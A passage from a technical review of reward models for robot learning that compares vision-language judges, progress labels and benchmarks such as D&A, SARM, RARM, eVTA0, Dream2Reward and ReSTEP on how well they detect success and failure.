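For the square nut, the new instruction removed a few false positives but also most of the true positives. The zeros are probably optimistic, because they come from the same three demonstrations per task that the search used. The incomplete clips also come only from attempts that later succeeded, so they do not show a nut jammed at an angle.

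Policies still learned better with the rewritten instructions. On four Meta-World tasks, success was up to 40% higher than with other rewards from pretrained models. But some of the instructions are odd. One describes a blue stick as red, and another requires the robot to lift the box off the table as well as close it, although the original task was only to close it. Such details may match the judge's errors or quirks of the simulator and stop working when the scene changes.

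### A real lid on a real pot

The researchers also tested Demo2Reward on a real Franka arm that started each attempt holding a lid and had to put it on a pot. The original instruction was "Cover the pot with the lid." The rewritten one adds that the lid must rest stably on the pot, untilted and free of the gripper.

After about 100 attempts, the policy trained with the new instruction had a success rate 20% higher than the one trained with the original. It did about as well as a policy trained on the reference measure of success. But that measure checked only whether the gripper was within 2.5 centimetres of a target horizontally and 3.5 centimetres vertically, so a lid held slightly above the rim could count as a success. The experiment is good evidence that fewer false positives help a real robot learn, but it can't show whether the judge distinguished a hovering lid from a resting one.

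In the main experiments, the judge received five frames from each attempt and gave one reward at the end. On two Meta-World tasks, pushing a mug under a coffee machine and closing a box, policies did worse when the judge received the full video or only the final frame. The researchers suggest that a long series of images makes the question harder for the model. A single image, however, may not show what has changed. Adding a demonstration to the prompt or having the model explain its answer also made the policies worse, and using a model four times as large did not improve them substantially. The experiments measured how well the policies performed, not the timing of the judge's answers, so a different number of frames could be best for locating a success.

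### Describing the scene before judging it

Some false positives may come from the question itself. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and requested rewards for "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a short program that rewarded any change between neighbouring frames, so it rewarded folding too. The researchers attribute such errors to confirmation bias, a tendency to accept that the robot is doing what the prompt describes.

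D&A (short for "describe and assess") withholds the instruction from the model while it describes the video. The first prompt asks the model to list the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones. Another asks it to describe each sampled frame using that list. The last prompt gives the model the instruction and the descriptions, but not the images, and asks it to write down what the finished state would look like and then give each frame a percentage.

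The object list was essential. Memmel and colleagues measured how well the final scores ranked attempts by quality, on a scale from −1 to 1. Direct questioning reached 0.486, and adding a written success criterion raised this to 0.561. Separating description from judgement without the object list lowered it to 0.457, because the descriptions sometimes left out the object that mattered. With all three parts, the result was 0.626. The gains quoted in the paper's text are larger than these numbers support.

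On their own benchmark of 14 difficult tasks, Memmel and colleagues obtained these results:

| Method | Ordering of attempts |
|---|---|
| D&A with GPT-6 Astra | 0.79 |
| D&A with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 |
| Robometer | 0.56 |
| Direct question to Gemini 3 Flash | 0.44 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.43 |
| GVL with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.27 |
| TOPReward with Qwen 8B | 0.24 |

TOPReward did poorly here despite its success on ManiRewardBench. These tasks are harder, and part of the gap comes from its weaker model, since even asking Gemini 3 Flash directly worked better. In a training experiment on a real robot arm, the initial policy kept picking up an ice cream cone instead of a fruit and succeeded 10% of the time. Training with rewards from D&A raised this to 100% in about 90 minutes. TOPReward also gave high rewards for picking up the cone, and with its rewards the policy's success rate ended at 5%.

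The newest models need D&A less. On RoboReward's benchmark, D&A with GPT-6 Astra had an average error of 0.63 points, but asking the older GPT-5.5 directly, with extra reasoning, gave the same error. On Robometer's test recordings, D&A with Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.734, well above Robometer's 0.648, but asking Argon directly worked about as well. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Google trained Argon on those recordings.

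One task was to press the enter key, where success appears only as a brief change on a screen that is gone by the final frame. D&A gave the successful attempt a high score and the near miss a score close to zero, while Robometer scored them almost equally. Describing the whole video helped because a judge with only the last image would have had no evidence of success.

D&A can overrate a near miss. A robot that had to measure exactly 16 grams of coffee stopped at 14.8, and D&A gave it a final score of 92%. The description was correct, but the missed condition was scored as nearly complete progress.

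### Requiring a confident yes

The judge in *VLAW* is a Qwen3-VL-4B model fine-tuned on labelled attempts. It receives 16 frames of each attempt and accepts a "yes" only if the probability of that answer is above 0.8. In the check on 40 attempts, direct answers without the threshold accepted 8 of 18 failures and rejected 7 of 22 successes, so about a third of the accepted attempts were failures.

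Raising the threshold can remove false positives, but it can also reject attempts that succeeded. This mattered less for VLAW because it generated 500 simulated attempts per task and trained only on those that passed. Losing one success matters more when a robot succeeds only twice in an afternoon.

A higher threshold delays the success signal. If the task is finished at frame 10, and the probability of yes is 0.7 at frame 9 and 0.9 at frame 10, a threshold of 0.5 fires too early and one of 0.8 fires at the right frame. But a threshold of 0.8 still fires too early if the model gives the hovering lid a probability of 0.95. The right threshold also depends on the prompt and the model. TOPReward's average score for 150 successful attempts with the correct instruction was −1.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 19%, so a threshold of 0.8 would probably reject many of those successes.

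### What a judgement costs and how finely it can place success

The table compares these methods with a frozen alignment score, as their developers used them.

| Method | Needs besides an instruction | Model runs per attempt | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3M or CLIP score | Nothing | One run of a small network per frame | Every frame, but no fixed score means "done" |
| SuccessVQA | Attempts with the success frame marked | One per clip | About seven seconds |
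| RL-VLM-F | Model comparisons during practice | One run of a small network per frame | Every frame, with unreliable labels for similar images |
| GVL | A model that gives usable percentages | One for all sampled frames | Nearest sampled frame |
| TOPReward | Access to word probabilities | One per video length | Nearest sampled length |
| Demo2Reward | 3–10 labelled demonstrations | One | End of the attempt only |
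| D&A | A strong general model | Three | Interpolated between sampled frames, after the attempt |

D&A usually scores eight sampled frames and interpolates linearly between them. In a ten-second attempt, the samples are about 1.4 seconds apart, so the reward can start to climb more than a second before the lid lands. *RM-VLM* (2026) includes a baseline in which the model identifies the moment of success directly. The model receives numbered frames and must return the first one at which the whole task is complete, or −1 if there is none. In one environment, it receives only every eighth frame, so even a perfect answer could be seven frames late.

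Asking more often would time success more precisely but take longer. Across four Gemini models, D&A took 24 to 58 seconds and cost 1.5 to 6 cents per attempt. That is acceptable once per attempt, but a robot that acts ten times a second would take at least 240 steps before it got an answer. A smaller judge can be much faster. RoboJev takes ten frames and outputs probabilities of success and failure without writing any text. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, reports 0.26 seconds per judgement on an Nvidia H100 and about 19 cents per thousand judgements, not counting video processing. At that speed, it could check an attempt every few steps.

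On new attempts by the type of robot it was trained on, RoboJev's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures averaged 95.2%. The extra training brought no gain on robots from other laboratories, where RoboJev ranked a success above a failure 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model it started from.

*FailBench* (2026) found the same problem across 13 judges and 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Models built to detect robot failures did consistently worse than general ones. The best judge had an average accuracy of 77%, again weighting successes and failures equally. Judges did much better when a large movement of an object was enough to establish success, and were close to chance when success depended on fine physical contact. Carrying the lid to the pot is a large movement, but the difference between frames 9 and 10 is contact with the rim. Cropping the images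 to the area that decides the outcome raised the best judge's accuracy by 2.3 points but did not solve the cases that depend on contact.

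## Replacing elapsed time as the measure of progress

A judge that could always tell a resting lid from a hovering one would prevent many false positives, but better perception would not correct ReWiND's score for the hovering lid, because the training label for that frame is 0.9. Like most of the objectives discussed so far, the label is based on the assumption that later frames of a successful video are closer to success. R3M's language loss and VLC's ranking loss apply this assumption to the order of frames, VIP counts the steps left until the last frame, and ReWiND and Robometer use the elapsed fraction of the video as a target.

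### Where time and progress come apart

Suppose a second robot takes 20 frames to put the lid on because it holds the lid above the pot from frame 9 to frame 19 while lining it up. The picture barely changes during those frames, but its label rises from 0.45 to 0.95. A model that scores single images can't fit all of these labels, and its squared error is lowest if it outputs their average, 0.70. A model that receives the whole video can fit them by counting frames, which is worse. Extra footage at the end also distorts the labels. If the camera runs for ten more frames after the original ten-frame attempt, the label at the moment of success drops from 1 to 0.5.

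Retries and undone steps more directly violate the assumption that progress rises with elapsed time, since the label keeps rising even while a dropped lid falls. The label also barely changes when a single short contact decides the task. A ten-second video at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, so the one-frame step from hovering to resting raises the label by about 0.003.

In their July 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of labels that rise at a fixed rate. Completing a major subgoal can move a task forward suddenly, while searching or careful alignment can produce a long plateau. During a plateau, a model has to distinguish slow but useful work from no progress. They also criticise coarse sampling, because models that use a few frames, short clips or a handful of progress levels can miss a slight misalignment, an unstable grasp or the first sign of a failed contact.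 They suggest sampling more finely and adding signals such as force and touch.

Fixing one of these problems may help little if the other remains. Sampling frames more often does little for the lid if the labels still rise by the same amount at every frame. Better labels also help little unless a sampled frame shows the lid touching the rim.

### SARM's stages

SARM was built for long tasks of widely varying duration, such as folding a T-shirt. Chen and colleagues point out that flattening a crumpled shirt takes many more movements in some demonstrations than in others. Time-based labels can therefore give the same fully flattened shirt any progress value from 0.2 to 0.8.

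They had people divide each video into named stages by marking where each one starts and ends. Let $\bar\alpha_k$ be the average share of a video that stage $k$ takes up, and $P_{k-1}$ the sum of these shares for all earlier stages. A frame $t$ in stage $k$, which runs from $s_k$ to $e_k$, gets the label

$$y_t=P_{k-1}+\bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k}$$

For the larger of two T-shirt datasets, with 500 demonstrations, this gives:

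| Stage | Average share of the video | Label at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Grab the shirt from the pile | 5% | 0.05 |
| Move it to the centre | 5% | 0.10 |
| Flatten it | 25% | 0.35 |
| Fold it | 55% | 0.90 |
| Put it in the corner | 10% | 1.00 |

A flattened shirt now gets 0.35 however long the flattening took. Within a stage, the labels still rise in a straight line, and each stage's share of the total still depends on how long it usually lasts. If placing the lid takes 10% of an average video, the robot already scores 0.9 before it starts to lower the lid. Someone could change this by choosing the shares by hand, for instance giving the placement half of the total.

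SARM has two networks. One classifies the current stage and learns with a cross-entropy loss. The other estimates how much of that stage is complete and learns with a squared-error loss. Both receive the first frame of the attempt and eight more at one-second intervals. In the sorting test by Chen and colleagues, SARM got 35 of 36 attempts right and ReWiND got 27. SARM's score fell to 27 with frames half a second apart and to 28 with frames two seconds apart. The half-second result doesn't show that finer sampling is harmful, because the eight frames then covered only half as much time.

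They then used the scores to decide which parts of 200 hours of demonstrations a policy should copy. A segment got full weight if the score rose by more than 0.01 over the next 25 actions and no weight if it fell. Other segments usually got a weight in between. The table shows the number of successes in 12 attempts.

| Demonstrations used | Starting from a flat shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
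|---|---|---|
| All, with equal weight | 1 | 0 |
| Only those shorter than two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| All, weighted by ReWiND's score | 6 | 3 |
| All, weighted by SARM's score | 10 | 8 |

The second row is a test of time as a measure of quality. Keeping the fast demonstrations helped with folding but did not teach the robot to get a crumpled shirt flat enough to fold.

SARM's labels require people to go through hundreds of videos for a single task. Chen and colleagues also excluded demonstrations with serious mistakes, so the original labels never fall. The model learned about setbacks only from rewound videos.

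### RARM's reference video and confidence gate

RARM needs no stage labels, only one successful video of the task. It looks for the part of this reference that best matches what the robot is doing now. The matching network compares clips of five frames, and it learned from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, without any robot data. For a clip $a$, let $\mathcal{P}$ be other clips from the same part of the video. The set $\mathcal{N}$ contains clips from elsewhere in the video, clips from other videos, and clips from the same part played backwards. With $g$ as the network's similarity score, the loss is

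$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}e^{g(a,p)/\tau}}{\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}e^{g(a,p)/\tau}+\sum_{n\in\mathcal{N}}e^{g(a,n)/\tau}}$$

Like LOReL's swapped images, the reversed clips keep the network from relying on the objects alone.

During practice, RARM finds the reference clip $r_j$ most similar to the robot's latest clip $c_t$. Each reference clip has a progress value $\pi_j$, which is its position in time. The robot's progress $p_t$ moves up to $\pi_j$ only if this is higher than before and the match is good enough:

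$$g(c_t,r_j)\ \ge\ \max_k g(r_j,r_k)-0.5$$

The right-hand side is the best score that $r_j$ gets from any clip in the reference, minus some slack. The robot receives a reward of 1 when its progress rises and 0 otherwise. Suppose the best score for the clip of the hovering lid is 3.0 and the slack is 0.5, so the threshold is 2.5. A robot holding the lid above the pot might score 2.8 and get its reward once. A robot that has dropped the lid beside the pot might score only 1.9 against its closest match and get no reward.

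RARM therefore still takes its progress values from elapsed time, but only their order matters, because every advance earns the same reward. The robot neither gains nor loses reward by pausing. The final contact earns no more than any other advance, so RARM relies on its separate success signal to reward finishing the task.

*RARM* also compares how much reward different models give to a failed attempt. For one successful and one failed attempt at folding a cloth, it adds a point each time a model's progress estimate exceeds its previous maximum, then divides the failed attempt's total by the successful attempt's.

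| Model | Failure's reward as a share of the success's |
|---|---|
| RARM | 0.50 |
| VIP | 0.82 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.84 |
| Robometer | 0.88 |
| GVL | 0.97 |
| RARM without the confidence threshold | about 1.89 |

RARM's developers chose this test, and it suits their model. It awards points by the rule RARM already uses, which ignores the size of each rise. An estimate that rises from 0.40 to 0.41 and then 0.42 earns as many points as one that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 and then 1.00. A model that correctly gives the failed attempt a low score could therefore do badly because of small fluctuations. The test also uses only one pair of attempts, so the ranking of the models means little. The last row is more informative because it compares RARM with and without the threshold. Without it, the failed attempt earned almost twice as many points as the successful one.

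The training results are stronger evidence. *RARM* reports these numbers of successes in 30 attempts on a real two-armed robot, after 90 practice attempts per task:

| Task | Before practice | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Take an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between hands | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

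On the hand-over task, the policy trained with Robometer's reward performed worse than the one trained with the success signal alone. RARM had the advantage of a successful video of each task, which Robometer does not use.

Another test pushed the robot's arm out of place partway through simulated tasks. RARM's policies succeeded in 95.6% of undisturbed attempts and 48.2% of attempts with a 20-centimetre push. Robometer's succeeded in 48.8% and 23.7%. Both lost about half of their successes, so RARM's lead after the larger push comes from its higher success rate without a push. But RARM's policies were more robust to a 10-centimetre push, keeping 83% of their undisturbed success rate, compared with 71% for Robometer's.

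*RARM* acknowledges that small changes in contact may be invisible to its cameras. Repetitive tasks are also difficult, because the same picture appears at several points in the reference. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that when a robot has to move several objects, picking up the first looks much like picking up the second. They recommend that models record which subgoals are complete.

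### The chance of eventual success

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, replace progress with a probability. Let $S$ be 1 if the attempt ends in success and 0 if it fails. The score at step $t$ is the chance of success given everything the camera has recorded so far:

$$r_t=P(S=1\mid o_0,\ldots,o_t)$$

This quantity has no reason to rise with time. In fact, its expected value at the next step always equals its current value:

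$$\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}\mid o_0,\ldots,o_t]=r_t$$

If a policy succeeds 70% of the time once it has the lid above the pot, the hovering lid scores 0.70. The score then rises to 1 if the lid comes to rest on the pot and falls to 0 if the lid can't be recovered, so the average final score is $0.7\times1+0.3\times0=0.7$. A pause doesn't change the score unless it makes success less likely.

The size of the final jump depends on how often the policy succeeds once the lid is hovering. If the robot nearly always succeeds, the hovering lid might score 0.95, and placing it adds only 0.05. If the robot succeeds one time in twenty, the hovering lid scores 0.05, and placing it adds 0.95. The jump is therefore largest for policies that have yet to learn the last step, which is when a large jump is most useful.

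The model, called eVTA₀, learns these probabilities from attempts labelled only as successes or failures. At the last step, its target $y_t$ is the outcome. At earlier steps, the target is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model, $\hat p^-$, which also receives the next observation:

$$y_t=\hat p^-(o_{t+1},\ldots),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\big(\hat p(o_t,\ldots)-y_t\big)^2$$

This procedure spreads information about the outcome backwards from later frames to earlier ones. Once the model has learned that a lid on the rim means success, the frame before it also gets a high target, but only to the extent that such frames usually lead to success. Wu and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the procedure recovers the true probabilities.

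The practical version differs from the ideal in two ways that matter for near misses. It uses only five recent observations, so it can't distinguish a lid that has just arrived above the pot from one that has hovered there for a minute. Wu and colleagues also give failed attempts a final target above zero if they resemble successful ones, because some attempts run out of time when they are close to completion. This adjustment therefore raises the score of an attempt that ends with the lid still hovering.

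The model was trained on 1,600 attempts in each of two simulators and compared with a version of Robometer trained further on the same tasks. "Reversed" means that the demonstration plays backwards, so the score should fall.

| Simulator and model | Order of frames | Order of frames, reversed | Successes above failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, Robometer | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| LIBERO, eVTA₀ | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
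| Meta-World, Robometer | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Meta-World, eVTA₀ | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

In LIBERO, eVTA₀ had a lower value-order correlation than Robometer but was better at separating successes from failures. The comparison favours eVTA₀, however, because it was trained on attempts from the same kind of policy as the test attempts, whereas the additional failures in Robometer's training data came from demonstrations with random disturbances.

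In one failed attempt to put a bowl on a plate, eVTA₀'s score rose when the robot lifted the bowl, fell when the placement became unstable, and stayed low after the bowl tipped over, whereas Robometer's score stayed high.

Policies that practised with eVTA₀'s score for 6,400 attempts improved by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points on the four LIBERO suites. On the suite of long tasks, the gain was 10.8 points, while a success-or-failure reward lowered performance by 1.4 points and Robometer's reward lowered it by 13.8. The listed settings include only one random seed, so the smaller differences may not appear again in repeated runs.

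A probability that depends on the policy goes out of date as the policy improves, so Wu and colleagues retrained the reward model on new attempts after each round of practice on real robots. Overall success rose by 20–26% and was 8–12% higher than with a fixed reward model and the same amount of data.

### Dream2Reward and the direction of each movement

A score for the current state leaves out how the robot got there. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each half-second of movement. Its model uses the instruction and the preceding frames to predict how the image embedding would change over the next half-second of a successful attempt. The reward depends on how well the actual change matches this prediction.

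Write $\mathbf{d}$ for the actual change and $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ for the predicted one. The score combines their directions and their lengths:

$$a=\cos(\mathbf{d},\hat{\mathbf{d}}),\qquad m=\exp\!\left(-\left|\log\frac{\lVert\hat{\mathbf{d}}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}\right|\right),\qquad r=a\,m-0.3\,(1-m)$$

A movement in the right direction and of the right size scores 1. If the direction is right but the movement covers only half the predicted distance, $m$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.35. A movement of the right size in the opposite direction scores −1. If the model predicts movement and nothing moves, $m$ is close to 0 and the score is about −0.3, so a robot that holds the lid still in midair loses reward at every step.

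The model learns only from videos of people and robots succeeding at tasks, without labels for progress or failure. It still learns from what usually happens next, but it can learn the same movement from a long video or a short one.

This reward is least reliable over the last few millimetres of lowering the lid, where reliability matters most, because the image changes very little there. Zhang and colleagues prove that a prediction error of size $\varepsilon$ can change the main part of the score, $a\,m$, by at most $3\varepsilon/\ell$, where $\ell$ is a lower limit on the length of the predicted change. This guarantee weakens as the expected change gets smaller.

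Unlike changes in a progress score, these rewards also don't cancel out when the robot returns to where it started. Suppose the model always expects a movement of one unit forwards. Two such movements earn 2.0. Jumping back two units in a single step subtracts only 0.65, because the penalty for moving in the wrong direction is smaller when the movement is also the wrong size. The robot ends up where it started with a net reward of 1.35. Policy training rescales the rewards, which would change these figures. Zhang and colleagues do not report robots collecting reward this way, but longer practice might lead to it.

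The failure-detection test used 400 recordings of four real tasks. The chance that a randomly chosen success scored above a randomly chosen failure was 0.95 for Dream2Reward, 0.93 for Robometer and 0.41 for Robo-Dopamine. The two high scores are weaker evidence of failure detection than they look, because 200 of the 234 successes were demonstrations by people, while all 166 failures came from a trained policy. A score based only on whether a person was controlling the robot would reach about 0.93.

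Dream2Reward's rewards seem to depend less on elapsed time. On recordings from RoboArena, the mutual information between reward and elapsed time, which is zero when the two are independent, was 0.011 for Dream2Reward, 0.083 for Robometer and 0.042 for Robo-Dopamine. Random rewards would also score near zero, but Dream2Reward gave below-neutral rewards to 74.5% of the steps in poorly rated attempts, compared with 41.3% for Robometer.

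In simulation, policies learned to close a drawer and a microwave almost perfectly from Dream2Reward alone, without a success signal. Policies trained with Robo-Dopamine learned neither task. For the microwave, the true success rate was 0.5% among the fifth of test points with the highest Robo-Dopamine rewards and 100% among the fifth with the highest Dream2Reward rewards. But as with RoboCLIP's three tasks, the reward didn't have to mark the end of the task.

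On the four real tasks, policies trained with Dream2Reward's scores succeeded in 69 of 200 attempts, compared with 56 for Robometer, 45 for Robo-Dopamine and 34 for plain imitation. The lead over Robometer is small enough to be due to chance, although Dream2Reward came first on every task.

### A benchmark with mistakes and recoveries

In October 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues released ReSTEP, a dataset for testing whether progress estimates fall when something goes wrong (*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*). It contains 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours in total, of a real robot either handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. People marked the stages of each recording and the frames in which the robot made a mistake, such as closing its gripper on nothing or dropping an object. The robot made mistakes in 263 recordings, and it recovered and succeeded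 in all of them.

As in SARM, progress rises in a straight line within each stage. During a mistake it falls. If progress was $v$ before a mistake lasting $L$ frames, and had been rising by $\alpha$ per frame, it now drops per frame by

$$\beta=\min\!\left(\alpha,\frac{v}{L}\right)$$

The target for progress falls while the robot is making a mistake, then rises at the rate needed to reach the correct value at the end of the stage. Suppose the target is 0.60 and has been rising by 0.01 per frame when the robot makes a mistake that lasts ten frames. The target falls to 0.50. If the stage should end at 0.80 and 20 frames remain, the target then rises by 0.015 per frame.

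Measured progress now changes in the right direction, but the size of a decrease still depends on elapsed time. A bottle that slips out of the gripper in two frames lowers progress by 0.02, even if the robot has to start the grasp again. A slow fumble that does no lasting harm could lower it much more.

Wang and colleagues compare a model's estimates with these targets by average error, rank correlation, and how closely changes in slope match. They avoid ordinary value-order correlation because it penalises a model for correctly lowering its estimate. They also introduce REMORA, a model that keeps a running memory of the video and outputs probabilities for 201 levels of progress. When two stages look alike, the probabilities may peak at both 0.2 and 0.8. Their average, 0.5, would match neither stage, so REMORA picks the peak closest to its previous estimate.

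| Task and model | Average error | Rank correlation with targets |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels, REMORA | 0.011 | 0.999 |
| Parcels, SARM | 0.018 | 0.988 |
| Bottles, REMORA | 0.033 | 0.959 |
| Bottles, REMORA without peak selection | 0.060 | 0.870 |
| Bottles, SARM | 0.035 | 0.978 |

SARM learned from the same targets. REMORA's errors in slope were about a third of SARM's on both tasks, but SARM ranked the frames better on the bottle task, which has far more mistakes.

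The averages give little information about the mistakes. In the test set, 25 of the 120 bottle recordings contain a mistake, but only one of the 196 parcel recordings does. Across the whole bottle dataset, mistakes take up about 3% of the frames with stage labels, so a model could ignore them all and still have a low average error. Reporting the error on those frames separately would be a better test. Every recording also ends in success, so the benchmark has no near misses.

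### The case for time-based labels

A program can label any video of a completed task by elapsed time, including videos of people, without anyone watching the footage. This let ReWiND and Robometer draw on large collections of robot recordings. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues call such labels highly scalable, while frame-by-frame human labels are expensive and subjective, especially for long tasks that people can do in several ways.

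The alternatives are harder to extend to new tasks. SARM used 700 annotated demonstrations for one kind of garment, and eVTA₀ needed 1,600 robot attempts per simulator. RARM and Dream2Reward avoid most of this work, but they still learn from the order of events in ordinary videos.

Elapsed time is a fair approximation of progress for short tasks done at a steady pace. Chen and colleagues accept that it may be good enough for picking up a cup. Pauses at random points should largely average out over many videos, but the pause before a delicate contact won't, because people and robots tend to slow down at the same place. The near miss therefore takes up a large share of the video.

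A person could correct much of this by marking one frame per video, the first in which the task has succeeded. A program could then give the earlier frames labels that rise to just under 0.5, and label the marked frame and all later ones 1.0. In the ten-frame lid video, the hovering lid would get 0.45 and the resting lid 1.0.
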